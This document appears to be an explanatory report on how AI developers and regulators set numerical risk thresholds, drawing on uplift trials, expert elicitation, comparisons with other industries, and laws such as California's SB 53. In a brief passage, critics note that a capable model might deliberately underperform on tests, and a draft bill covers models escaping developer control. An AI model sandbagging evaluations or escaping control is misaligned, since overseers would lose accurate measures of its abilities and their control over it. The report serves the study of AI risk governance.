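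The available tests do not fill the gap. Anterola and colleagues looked for a test that leading models have not already mastered, that the research community has validated, and that covers an attack from start to finish, but found none. The tests they reviewed mostly measure knowledge and planning, while the main obstacles to an attack are physical access and practical laboratory skill.

An invented example with two stages shows why this matters. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of planning an attack correctly and a 1% chance of carrying out the laboratory work, so the overall chance of success is 0.5%. A model that made the planning perfect would raise the overall chance only to 1%. A model that gave no help with planning but raised the chance of success in the laboratory to 10% would raise the overall chance to 5%.

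Anterola and colleagues warn against being too reassured by this. Attackers may have several ways to get past an obstacle, and two independent routes that each have a 10% chance of working give a 19% chance that at least one works. Laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design may also be weakening the practical obstacles.

Some of the most relevant evidence comes from Anthropic's trials with experts, which compare the quality of plans written with and without a model. Scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without a model, and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5, just below the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Claude Opus 4.6 then seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small, and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so a difference of 0.03 from the warning level means very little.

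Anterola and colleagues describe what a threshold would look like but don't provide a working one. Experts would estimate how much a model helps attackers at each stage, and a computer would combine their estimates in many simulated scenarios. A model would cross the threshold if, for example, attackers' chance of success at least doubled in a tenth of the scenarios. The improvement would have to come from the stages that now hold attackers back. Nobody has yet published the estimates this requires.

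### A limit on the rate of progress

Automated AI research has no single route to harm, so Anterola and colleagues measure how fast AI improves. They propose a threshold of five times the normal rate of progress, sustained for at least three months.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies both set thresholds for the speed of AI progress, which can be compared by how much extra progress they imply. Anthropic's threshold is two years' worth of progress in one year, which is one year more than normal. OpenAI's is progress at five times the 2024 rate for "several months". If "several" means three, a company would make 15 months of progress in three months, which is also one year more than normal. If it means six, the extra progress is two years, so the thresholds are equivalent only if "several" means three.

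The measure of progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos Preview scored 161, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145. That is a gain of 43.6 points a year, compared with 16.4 between two earlier Claude models. Progress was therefore about 2.7 times the earlier rate, well below the threshold of five times.

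At the normal rate, Anthropic would have gained six points in those 134 days, but it gained 16. The extra ten points equal about seven months of normal progress, compared with the 12 months implied by the companies' thresholds. The normal rate is based on only two models, but it would have to be about half as high for Mythos Preview to reach the threshold.

This number is easier to check than an estimate of harm, but it does not measure how dangerous fast progress is. It also cannot show whether AI caused the acceleration, since a company may have bought more computing power. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress may deserve extra precautions whatever its cause, because it makes other AI risks grow faster.

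### Asking experts for the missing inputs

When data are lacking, risk analysts often use expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for numerical estimates. US nuclear regulators have used it for years. Murray, Barrett and colleagues adapt it to AI in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), and Anterola and colleagues take much of their approach from this work. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists it among current proposals for estimating AI risk.

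Analysts first break an attack into steps and estimate each one for attackers who don't use AI, drawing on incident records where they exist. They then choose a test and show experts one of its tasks. A typical question is how likely a criminal group would be to develop certain malware if this were the hardest task its AI model could reliably solve. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. After a group discussion, the experts revise their estimates individually and do not have to agree.

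A computer then picks an expert at random, draws a value for each step from that expert's range, and calculates the total harm. It repeats this many times to produce a range of possible totals. Anterola and colleagues have not yet done this for their estimates, so their $67.9 billion figure has no interval around it.

An early trial shows how far experts can disagree. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity specialists how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with a model's help. The chance without AI was set at 25%. The specialists worked in two groups and considered five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. These were the final estimates for a model that could solve the hardest of the five:

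| Group | Final estimates |
|---|---|
| A | 70%, 70%, 75% |
| B | 38%, 38% |

The average, 58%, is not close to anyone's view. Group A thought such a model would greatly help criminals with limited skills. Group B thought that real malware development is much messier than a self-contained puzzle, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. If a developer's limit allowed the chance of success to double, to 50%, everyone in group A would say the model exceeded it and everyone in group B would disagree.

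More puzzles would not settle this, because the experts disagree about what can be learned from puzzles about real attacks. Murray and colleagues recommend measuring human performance with and without a model. The trial was also small and short. Experts had 15 minutes per task, and the researchers excluded two of the seven who finished because those two had misunderstood the question.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, ran a larger study in which nine experts estimated the factors in a ransomware attack on small and medium-sized firms. The experts did not estimate steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI. They differed much more on quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than on probabilities, possibly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. One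 expert gave a figure three times lower than the value without AI, apparently having overlooked that value.

The scenario required up to 50 estimates from each expert, and such a study can take months. For a full set of nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play the part of five experts. Its probability estimates were on average within 6% of the human experts' estimates, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. In some of the cases they could compare, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the model's.

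A tenfold difference in estimated harm changes the derived cut-off tenfold. In the earlier invented example, the same tolerable harm would allow a compliance rate of either 1.4% or 14%. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

Expert estimates also go out of date when the tests they rely on do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55–60% of Cybench's tasks at the time of the study. By July 2026, the best score was about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues rejected the test because it no longer distinguishes the leading models.

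### Two opposite doubts

Some critics think nobody understands AI well enough to justify the confidence that company policies imply. Joe Collman, Joe Rogero and William Brewer argue this in a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of highly advanced AI. The series presents its authors' own views. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, they review the policies of five companies, the most recent from March 2025.

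They argue that a test shows only the least a model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it and a capable model might deliberately underperform. The policies cover only dangers that someone has identified, but the total risk includes those nobody has thought of. Anthropic also left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that poor understanding is a reason to estimate the risk with a wide margin of uncertainty, not to omit it.

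This objection applies to Anterola and colleagues' figures too. All ten types of attack they count are familiar kinds of cybercrime or sabotage. For approved users, these add $0.32 billion a year at the middle baseline. A 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an unforeseen disaster costing $1 trillion would add another $1 billion a year in expected losses, enough to change the verdict. Nobody can say with confidence whether the real chance is higher or lower.

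An essay in Breakthrough Journal argues that precise-looking estimates of catastrophe often rest on unexamined assumptions, and that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit. Its authors have spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental catastrophe, and say they have no special expertise in AI.

The essay's main example is a 2025 RAND Corporation study of how AI might cause human extinction. According to the essay, RAND ruled out nuclear war because there are too few warheads, but considered it plausible that AI could secretly produce enough greenhouse gas to make the planet uninhabitable. The essay asks why an AI that could secretly take over so much industry could not also build more warheads. RAND's conclusion depended on an assumption that it applied to only one of the two scenarios.

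Anterola and colleagues' estimate gives this view some support, since 73% of the added harm comes from low-skill attacks that already exist, such as phishing. If that is right, ordinary fraud defences may prevent more of the estimated harm than measures against elite hackers. But the 73% results from how the researchers divided the baseline, which is the kind of assumption the essay warns about.

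### What an explicit estimate adds

Neither doubt is a good reason to return to a cut-off with no derivation. A developer that simply limits compliance to 5% is also assuming how many people will attempt an attack, how often they will succeed and how much harm is tolerable, but without stating those assumptions. If the tolerable harm is $10 million a year, for example, a 5% cut-off makes sense only if a model that answered every harmful request would add no more than $200 million in harm a year, a figure critics can dispute once it is stated.

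Collman and colleagues also ask companies to publish numerical estimates, even if these are guesses, and to update them as understanding improves. They expect honest estimates to show that the companies are taking unacceptable risks, while the Breakthrough authors would presumably expect many estimates of catastrophic risk to shrink under scrutiny. Both groups can make their case more precisely if the inputs to the estimates are public.

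Because the inputs are published, readers can trace the effect of one correction. The AI Security Institute first reported that Mythos Preview had completed three of ten simulated attacks, and later reported six. In Anterola and colleagues' calculation, this change raises the added harm from $58.9 billion to $67.9 billion and lowers the permitted exposure from 1.7% to 1.5%, which hardly affects the verdict.

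Murray and colleagues add that numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong than verbal ones. If analysts predict a tenfold increase in damage and losses stay flat, they know they have to review their model. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute.

But most errors will be smaller than tenfold. An extra $67.9 billion a year is about 14% of the $500 billion baseline, which could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Researchers could not use total cybercrime losses to confirm or refute an increase of that size unless they measured losses the same way each year and could separate the effect of AI from other causes. Analysts can correct individual inputs sooner, for example by testing how often false identities get through the checks for approved users.

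In biology, the final estimate may never be tested against real attacks. Analysts can still measure how much a model helps people with particular laboratory tasks and use those measurements in place of the experts' guesses for those stages. The number of people who would attempt an attack will remain a judgement, and a developer that publishes a figure should give a range wide enough to include the views of experts who disagree.

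## Who decides how much risk is acceptable, and on what grounds

Even if analysts could predict exactly how much harm a model would cause, someone would still have to decide whether that harm was acceptable, because no test can settle that. The $10 million limit in the earlier examples was invented. A real developer would need the authority to set a limit and a reason for choosing $10 million over $1 million or $100 million.

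### Why evidence alone cannot fix a cut-off

The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic argument that scientists must make value judgments in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compares the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. A mistake about the drug could kill people, so we rightly demand much better evidence for the first claim. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

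The same applies to the claim that a model is safe to release. A 3% chance that the claim is wrong may be tolerable if the worst outcome is a wave of fraudulent emails, but far too high if it is a pandemic. The error-cost rule described earlier can set a limit on that chance, but only after someone has judged how bad each kind of error would be.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, instead of accepting or rejecting it, and leave the decision to the people who have to act. One hypothesis can also bear on many decisions. Wrongly concluding that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus is worse if the vaccine is meant for children than if it is meant for animals, so the scientist cannot assign a single level of harm to that mistake. This approach suits AI testing well, because an outside evaluator could report a 3% chance that a model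 is dangerous, and a developer could then apply one limit to an API and a stricter one to downloadable weights.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 3%, and so must have judged the evidence for it to be good enough. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that having a degree of confidence in something is different from accepting a claim about it. Philosophers still disagree about this.

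Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that researchers make choices that depend on the consequences of error long before they have a probability to report. Her main example is research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in rats. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers on three occasions between 1978 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who is unsure about a slide must still classify it. Counting doubtful cases as cancer raises the chance of a false alarm, and counting them as harmless raises the chance of missing a real danger.

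AI testers face many such doubtful cases. OpenAI had to decide whether a refusal counts as a correct answer, and METR had to decide whether a model that cheats has passed. Testers can preserve Jeffrey's division of labour by publishing the result under each rule, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol, but this is practical for only a few choices, because ten choices with two options each would produce 1,024 versions of the result. For the rest, testers can only say which kind of error each choice makes more likely.

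### "Appropriate" accuracy under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in medical devices or law enforcement, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", but it does not set a numerical cut-off. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies four choices that a provider must make before it can claim to meet this requirement. In each, technical work is hard to separate from a judgement about acceptable harm.

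Their example is software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in pictures of moles. One such app has a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. Because melanoma is rare, an app could score about as well by never reporting it. The table compares three invented apps on 10,000 moles, 20 of which are melanomas.

| App | Melanomas found | False alarms | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
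| A | 0 of 20 | 0 | 99.8% | 0% | – |
| B | 18 of 20 | 300 | 97.0% | 90% | 5.7% |
| C | 10 of 20 | 10 | 99.8% | 50% | 50% |

The provider first has to choose a measure. Accuracy gives the same weight to a missed cancer and a false alarm, so it ranks the useless app A level with C and above B. The provider could instead use recall, the share of melanomas that the app finds, or precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. It could also count each missed melanoma as *U* times as bad as a false alarm. App B does less harm than app C if *U* is above about 36. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that using any value of *U* assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health system, which some people reject on ethical grounds.

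Next, the provider must decide how to balance several measures. The F1 score, a common composite, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. App C scores 0.50 and app B only 0.11, although app C misses five times as many cancers. A weighted version of the score can favour recall, but the weight does not act in a simple proportional way, so an outside auditor would struggle to tell how the provider weighed recall against precision. Reporting the measures separately is clearer, although the provider then needs a cut-off for each.

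The third choice is how to measure performance. Melanoma can look different in different populations, so the test images should resemble those from the app's users. Developers often make sure that the test set has the right proportions of men and women, or of age groups, but this is much harder for combinations of characteristics. An app could work well for women overall and for black patients overall, yet badly for black women. Small test sets make this problem worse. App B found 18 of 20 melanomas, but the exact 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from 68% to 99%. If only two of the 20 were in patients with dark skin, the test would show almost nothing about how well the app works for them.

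The provider can set an acceptance threshold only after that. It can compare the app with a human, but it must decide whether that human should be an average dermatologist or the best one. The threshold also depends on what the app is for. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think an app that replaces dermatologists' yearly check-ups should perform better than dermatologists do, while one that supplements visits to a general practitioner could perform less well. If the app does something nobody did before, there is no human to compare it with, so the provider has to judge directly whether the possible harm is acceptable.

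European standards bodies are writing a technical standard on accuracy, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to cover mainly procedure and leave the hard choices to providers. Most providers are allowed to assess their own compliance if they document and justify the measures they used. An authority that later disagreed with a provider could therefore examine its justification, but would have no official number to compare it with.

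The AI Act's requirement applies to systems that are supposed to be accurate, whereas a high score on a test of hazardous knowledge is a warning sign. Still, an analyst who sets a cut-off on a hazard test has already made the same four choices: what to count, how to combine it with compliance, which questions to ask and how much uncertainty to allow.

### How large a catastrophe has to be

Legislators have been more willing to put numbers on severity. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, according to the text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, now uses the same definition, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

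California and New York both began with a higher threshold for the number of victims. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), which analyzes the July 2025 version of the bill, puts it at more than 100 people. Homeland Security Newswire's *California, New York Could Become First States to Enact Laws* reports the same figure for New York's original text. xAI's August 2025 framework also used 100 deaths or $1 billion before the company switched to California's definition.

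*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), which proposes grading companies' policies from A to F, sets a much higher threshold for catastrophe than California's law. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, so an attack that killed 1,000 people would be a catastrophe under the law but not under the rubric. The paper calls its cut-off "a somewhat arbitrary threshold".

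| Definition | People harmed | Damage | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Deciding which risks developers must plan for and report on |
| xAI, August 2025 | More than 100 deaths | More than $1 billion | Deciding which events the company's own policy focuses on |
| *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* | 10,000 deaths | $100 billion | Describing the risks that companies' policies are meant to control |

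Different purposes can justify different figures. A low figure makes sense for a duty to report, because an unnecessary report does little harm. The same figure would be more contentious in a law that banned models, since many useful technologies could contribute to an accident that injures 51 people.

The definitions imply different ratios of money to lives, which suggests that nobody derived them from a common principle. In both the rubric and xAI's first framework, $10 million corresponds to one death. For comparison, the US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at a little over $13 million when it weighs the costs and benefits of safety rules. California's final text implies $20 million per victim, and it counts serious injuries as well as deaths. That value doubled when the threshold fell from 100 people to 50 and the dollar figure stayed the same. The two limits are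 alternatives, and legislators may never have meant them as an exchange rate. But a developer that wanted to convert the definition into a single limit on harm would get a different answer depending on whether it used the number of victims or the dollar figure.

A risk threshold also needs a probability, and a definition of catastrophe sets only a severity. California's law covers a "foreseeable and material risk". Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* contrasts this with an earlier version of New York's bill, which required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. If "probable" means more likely than not, a 10% chance of thousands of deaths would not have qualified, though hardly anyone would call it immaterial. A developer can't tell from either phrase whether a chance of 1 in 100 a year is too high.

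Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) proposed a limit with both a severity and a frequency in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). An accident killing 50 or more people at an industrial site is intolerable under this limit if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The severity is almost the same as in California's law, but an engineer can check a plant against HSE's limit. Applying the limit to AI would also require deciding what the frequency refers to, such as each model or all models together. If 20 models each had a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing such an event every year, the chance that at least one of them did so would be about 1 in 250 a year.

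### Where older industries got their numbers

HSE took its limits largely from risks that people already ran. It developed the limits for nuclear power stations in 1988 and later extended them to other industries. For workers, the limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year, roughly the highest level that people in Britain's more dangerous occupations ordinarily accepted. HSE made the limit for the public ten times stricter, at 1 in 10,000, close to the average risk of dying in a road accident. It set 1 in a million as the level that most people would regard as negligible. HSE based the limit of one accident in 5,000 years on studies of the industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames, and on the risk that society had been prepared to tolerate there.

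A weakness of this method is that people may put up with a risk because they don't know about it or can't avoid it, which does not make it acceptable. HSE itself says that the upper limits rarely decide a case, because most industries are well within them and the duty to reduce risk further usually determines what they must do. The average British worker's risk of a fatal accident is now below 1 in 100,000 a year. Industry can therefore do much better than the limits, but this is not evidence that HSE set them in the right place.

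Aviation has something closer to a derivation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency sets it out in its guidance on the design of large aeroplanes:

1. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight-hours from operational and airframe-related causes.
2. About a tenth of these accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems, or one per 10 million hours. New designs should do no worse.
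3. An aircraft is assumed to have about 100 possible system failures that could be catastrophic.
4. Dividing the allowance equally gives each of them one per billion hours.

The guidance describes the figure of 100 as arbitrary. If engineers had assumed 1,000 possible failures, the limit would have been ten times stricter. The starting rule, that new aircraft should be no worse than old ones, is also a choice, though few passengers would object to it.

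Accident records have since supported the overall target, and flying has become much safer. The records cannot confirm the one-in-a-billion figure for a particular failure, since most types of aircraft never fly close to a billion hours. Engineers have to calculate it from the reliability of the parts and assumptions about how pilots will react. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this analysis can go wrong even when the limit is sound. Boeing's safety assessment wrongly classified unintended activation of the flight-control software MCAS in normal flight as less than catastrophic, so the strictest limit did not apply to it. The software contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people.

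The third famous limit, a one-in-a-million risk of cancer, started as a guess. Kathryn Kelly's *The Myth of 10⁻⁶ as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (1991) traces its history. In 1961, the statisticians Nathan Mantel and W. Ray Bryan suggested 1 in 100 million as a risk low enough to call a chemical virtually safe. Mantel later admitted that they had chosen the number arbitrarily. The US Food and Drug Administration proposed that figure in 1973 for residues of animal drugs in food, but its final rule in 1977 used 1 in a million. Other regulators adopted the new figure for quite different purposes.

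HSE's one in a million is a risk of death in a single year, whereas the American figure is a risk of cancer over a lifetime. Over 70 years, HSE's figure adds up to about 70 in a million, so the two regulators use the same phrase for limits that differ by a factor of about 70. The difference in the risk of death is even larger, because not every cancer is fatal.

Regulators could never have confirmed the cancer limit by counting cases. If a million Americans are exposed to a chemical at exactly that level, it will cause one extra case on top of the roughly 400,000 that would occur anyway. Regulators kept the number because it was low enough to reassure people and industry could usually meet it. A limit on AI help with biological weapons would be just as hard to check, but one on AI-assisted fraud would be easier, more like a limit in aviation, because fraud is common enough to count.

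| Limit | Origin | Has experience tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, 1 in 10,000 a year for the public | Comparison with risks people already ran | Partly: industries can meet it easily, but that does not show it is right |
| Aviation, 1 in a billion flight-hours for each failure | Derived from accident records, with one arbitrary step | The overall target, yes; the limit for a single failure, hardly |
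| Cancer, 1 in a million over a lifetime | A guess, which regulators later relaxed | No, the effect is too small to observe |

AI developers lack the accident record and the settled list of possible failures that the aviation method needs. It is also hard to choose a unit for the limit. If a service handled a billion requests a day, a limit of one catastrophe per billion requests would permit a catastrophe every day. A limit per model per year avoids that problem, but it lets the total risk grow with the number of models. AI companies also replace their models every few months, whereas aircraft designs stay the same for decades and need a regulator's certificate before they carry passengers.

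Each of the older limits contains an arbitrary step, which weakens the common objection that any numerical limit for AI would be arbitrary. The aviation limit is easier to defend than the cancer limit because the steps used to set it were published.

### Companies, regulators and the public

AI companies now make most decisions about how much risk is acceptable. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* explains that each developer sets its own standard because no universal one exists. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading companies promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate. The companies know their models best, and they can change a rule within weeks.

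Developers also have a conflict of interest. Suppose that delaying a model would cost its developer $1 billion and that a wrongful release would do $100 billion of damage. Under the error-cost rule, a developer that counts all the damage should release the model only if the chance of disaster is below about 1%. But if the developer would go bankrupt after paying $10 billion, and counts only its own losses, its limit rises to about 9%. An honest estimate of the risk would not correct this, because the developer would still be ignoring the losses that fall on others.

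Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice for setting risk thresholds. A regulator can count harm to people who have no stake in the company, apply the same limit to competitors and answer to an elected government. It is less clear whether a regulator could set these thresholds today. OpenAI has proposed a federal framework that includes evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the framework's most important requirements depend on methods that do not yet exist.

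Legislators have so far mostly avoided choosing an acceptable level of risk. California's SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of models that posed an "unreasonable" risk of catastrophe, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The committee's analysis of a later bill, SB 53, calls it "light-touch" and says it prescribes no particular standards. Developers must explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on this approach, with similar bills in states such as Illinois and Michigan. These laws specify which harms a company must discuss but let the company decide what likelihood of those harms is acceptable. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, which opposed the Californian bill, complained that it was "untethered to measurable standards".

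The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further. It is voluntary, but companies that sign its safety chapter can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. For each major risk, a signatory must:

- define measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It may add other measures, such as estimates of the risk itself;
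- explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and justify that method;
- apply a safety margin that allows for later improvements in the model, for tests that failed to draw out its full ability, and for safeguards that users get around.

A signatory may continue to develop a model or offer it to users only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to act, for example by adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model.

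The Code does not set the size of the margin, but its three reasons for having one suggest how a developer could calculate it. If danger begins at a score of 80% on some test, a developer that allows 5 points for later improvements and 4 for ability the tests missed would set its cut-off at 71%. If it also relies on safeguards, it needs a separate allowance for their failure. The Code's weak point is its first requirement, which a company can meet with a tier defined only by capability. The company can therefore comply without stating what level of harm, at what probability, it considers acceptable. The European Commission's AI Office can challenge the company's justification, which gives a regulator some influence, but the company still makes the initial decision.

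A third answer is that the people exposed to a risk should help decide how much of it to accept. Experts know more than the public about how likely an attack is, but they have no special expertise in how to weigh a small chance of mass death against faster medical research. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues similarly want developers to make such choices through deliberation and open disagreement, drawing on more than one discipline.

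HSE's nuclear limits show how this can work. After a long public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, its inspector, Frank Layfield, recommended in 1987 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk for the public to discuss. HSE did so the following year, invited comments and issued a revised version in 1992. Officials proposed and justified the numbers, and outsiders could respond before the numbers became settled practice. The process took about five years, and an AI company would replace its models many times in that period. A regulator could still use such a process to set the limit on harm, which need not change with each model, and let technical staff update the corresponding test scores.

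### Anthropic's draft law

On 16 October 2026, after Politico reported on it, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill in Congress that would set a legal cut-off for blocking a model. The law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), describes the bill as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals.

The draft uses California's numbers for a new purpose, deciding when the government could block a model's release or use. According to Baker Botts, the model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or its escape from its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Outside evaluators would have to report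 any "imminent" risk of this kind to the department within 72 hours.

According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, an Anthropic spokesperson told Bloomberg that the draft bill represents the proposals in the company's Advanced AI Framework of June 2026. The framework is less definite than the bill about who decides how much risk is acceptable. Under the bill, a judge would decide whether a risk is near enough to justify blocking the model. The framework lists several ways to give an agency power over dangerous models (Anthropic, 2026). The agency could seek fines or a ban on further releases if the developer's own risk assessment, or an independent evaluation, found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite the safeguards. One optional protection against overreach would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. If Congress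 chose that option, the developer and its evaluator would in effect decide what counts as significant.

The change from "significant" to "imminent" or "near-term" could matter more than the number of victims. Suppose a model creates a 2% chance each year of an attack that kills 5,000 people, an average of 100 deaths a year. Such an attack is 100 times as likely and 100 times as severe as the accident HSE considers intolerable at an industrial site. Few people would call that risk insignificant, but a judge could reasonably find that an attack with a 2% chance of happening this year is not imminent. The framework also covers automated AI research, which is not among the three sources of harm that Baker Botts lists.

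One good reason for a demanding test is that a government that could halt a model on a vague suspicion might use the power against a company it disliked. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* notes that the Trump administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon and made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Anthropic therefore has an interest in limiting such intervention. Baker Botts reports that the draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model.

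The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In June, Anthropic had said that Congress should do this only if federal law was at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading companies had done. But he considers it weaker than the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a rival bill for federal oversight of frontier AI that Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House of Representatives in the summer.

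Two states have adopted Anthropic's numbers in law, and a court could apply them to an accident that had already happened. For a model that has not yet harmed anyone, the judge would need to know how likely the harm must be before the government may step in. The summaries of the draft don't give that probability.

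## What happened when models reached companies' cut-offs

While models were far below companies' thresholds, publishing a threshold placed little burden on a company. In June 2025, Newman, Raman and colleagues wrote in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that models had started to approach these thresholds and that people would have to learn to say no to some releases. Since then several models have come close to a threshold or crossed one. Some companies added safeguards or held a model back, and some rewrote their thresholds.

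### How precisely companies had drawn their lines

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the published safety policies of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept for each type of danger. A policy scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% if it meets the highest standard.

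Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

The policies were especially weak on defining how much risk is tolerable. Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. No company described how it sets its tolerance, and none combined the severity of harm with its probability. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not state what probability of such harm it would accept.

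Cut-offs were also mostly vague. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds for capability, because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift is meaningful. No company scored above 10% on numerical cut-offs for safeguards against misuse. That score seems harsh for xAI, whose August 2025 framework required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. Stelling and colleagues may have counted that number as a measure of risk rather than of safeguards.

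The scores are based on documents, and a company may be more careful in private than its policy suggests. A company also gains points for a clear threshold, even one that is far too high. Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, which had helped write the policy of G42, the company in third place.

Two companies revised their policies during the study, and both removed numbers. Google DeepMind's earlier policy had a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI research, and gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The new version refers only to "historical rates". The company also merged two cyber thresholds, which had numerical benchmarks, into one without them.

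xAI's draft of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds, and the final version of August 2025 did not. In July, between the two, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. xAI had never formally adopted the draft, so it broke no promise, but anyone who had relied on those thresholds would have expected the company to respond to Grok 4's results.

A year later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the companies had published fuller policies, but that some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who makes the decision.

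### Claude Opus 4 and the 2.8 cut-off

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company's policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model needed the ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Opus 4 was the first Anthropic model to trigger these safeguards, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

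The system card for Opus 4 describes the trial that came closest to measuring this ability. Anthropic gave groups of 8–10 people up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists seven companies, of which only Anthropic had reported such a trial.

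Anthropic compared the average scores of a group with Opus 4 and a group without a model, and set two cut-offs for the ratio between them. A ratio of 2.8 or less would mean the risk was acceptable, and a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. The group with Opus 4 averaged 63% and the group without a model averaged 25%, a ratio of 2.53. This was below the lower cut-off, but Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway because the result was too close to 2.8 to rule out danger.

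The figures support that caution. If the internet group had scored 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 2.86. Anthropic reports a margin of ±13 percentage points on both averages. If these margins are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from roughly 1.8 to 3.6. If they are confidence intervals or standard errors, the interval for the ratio is wider.

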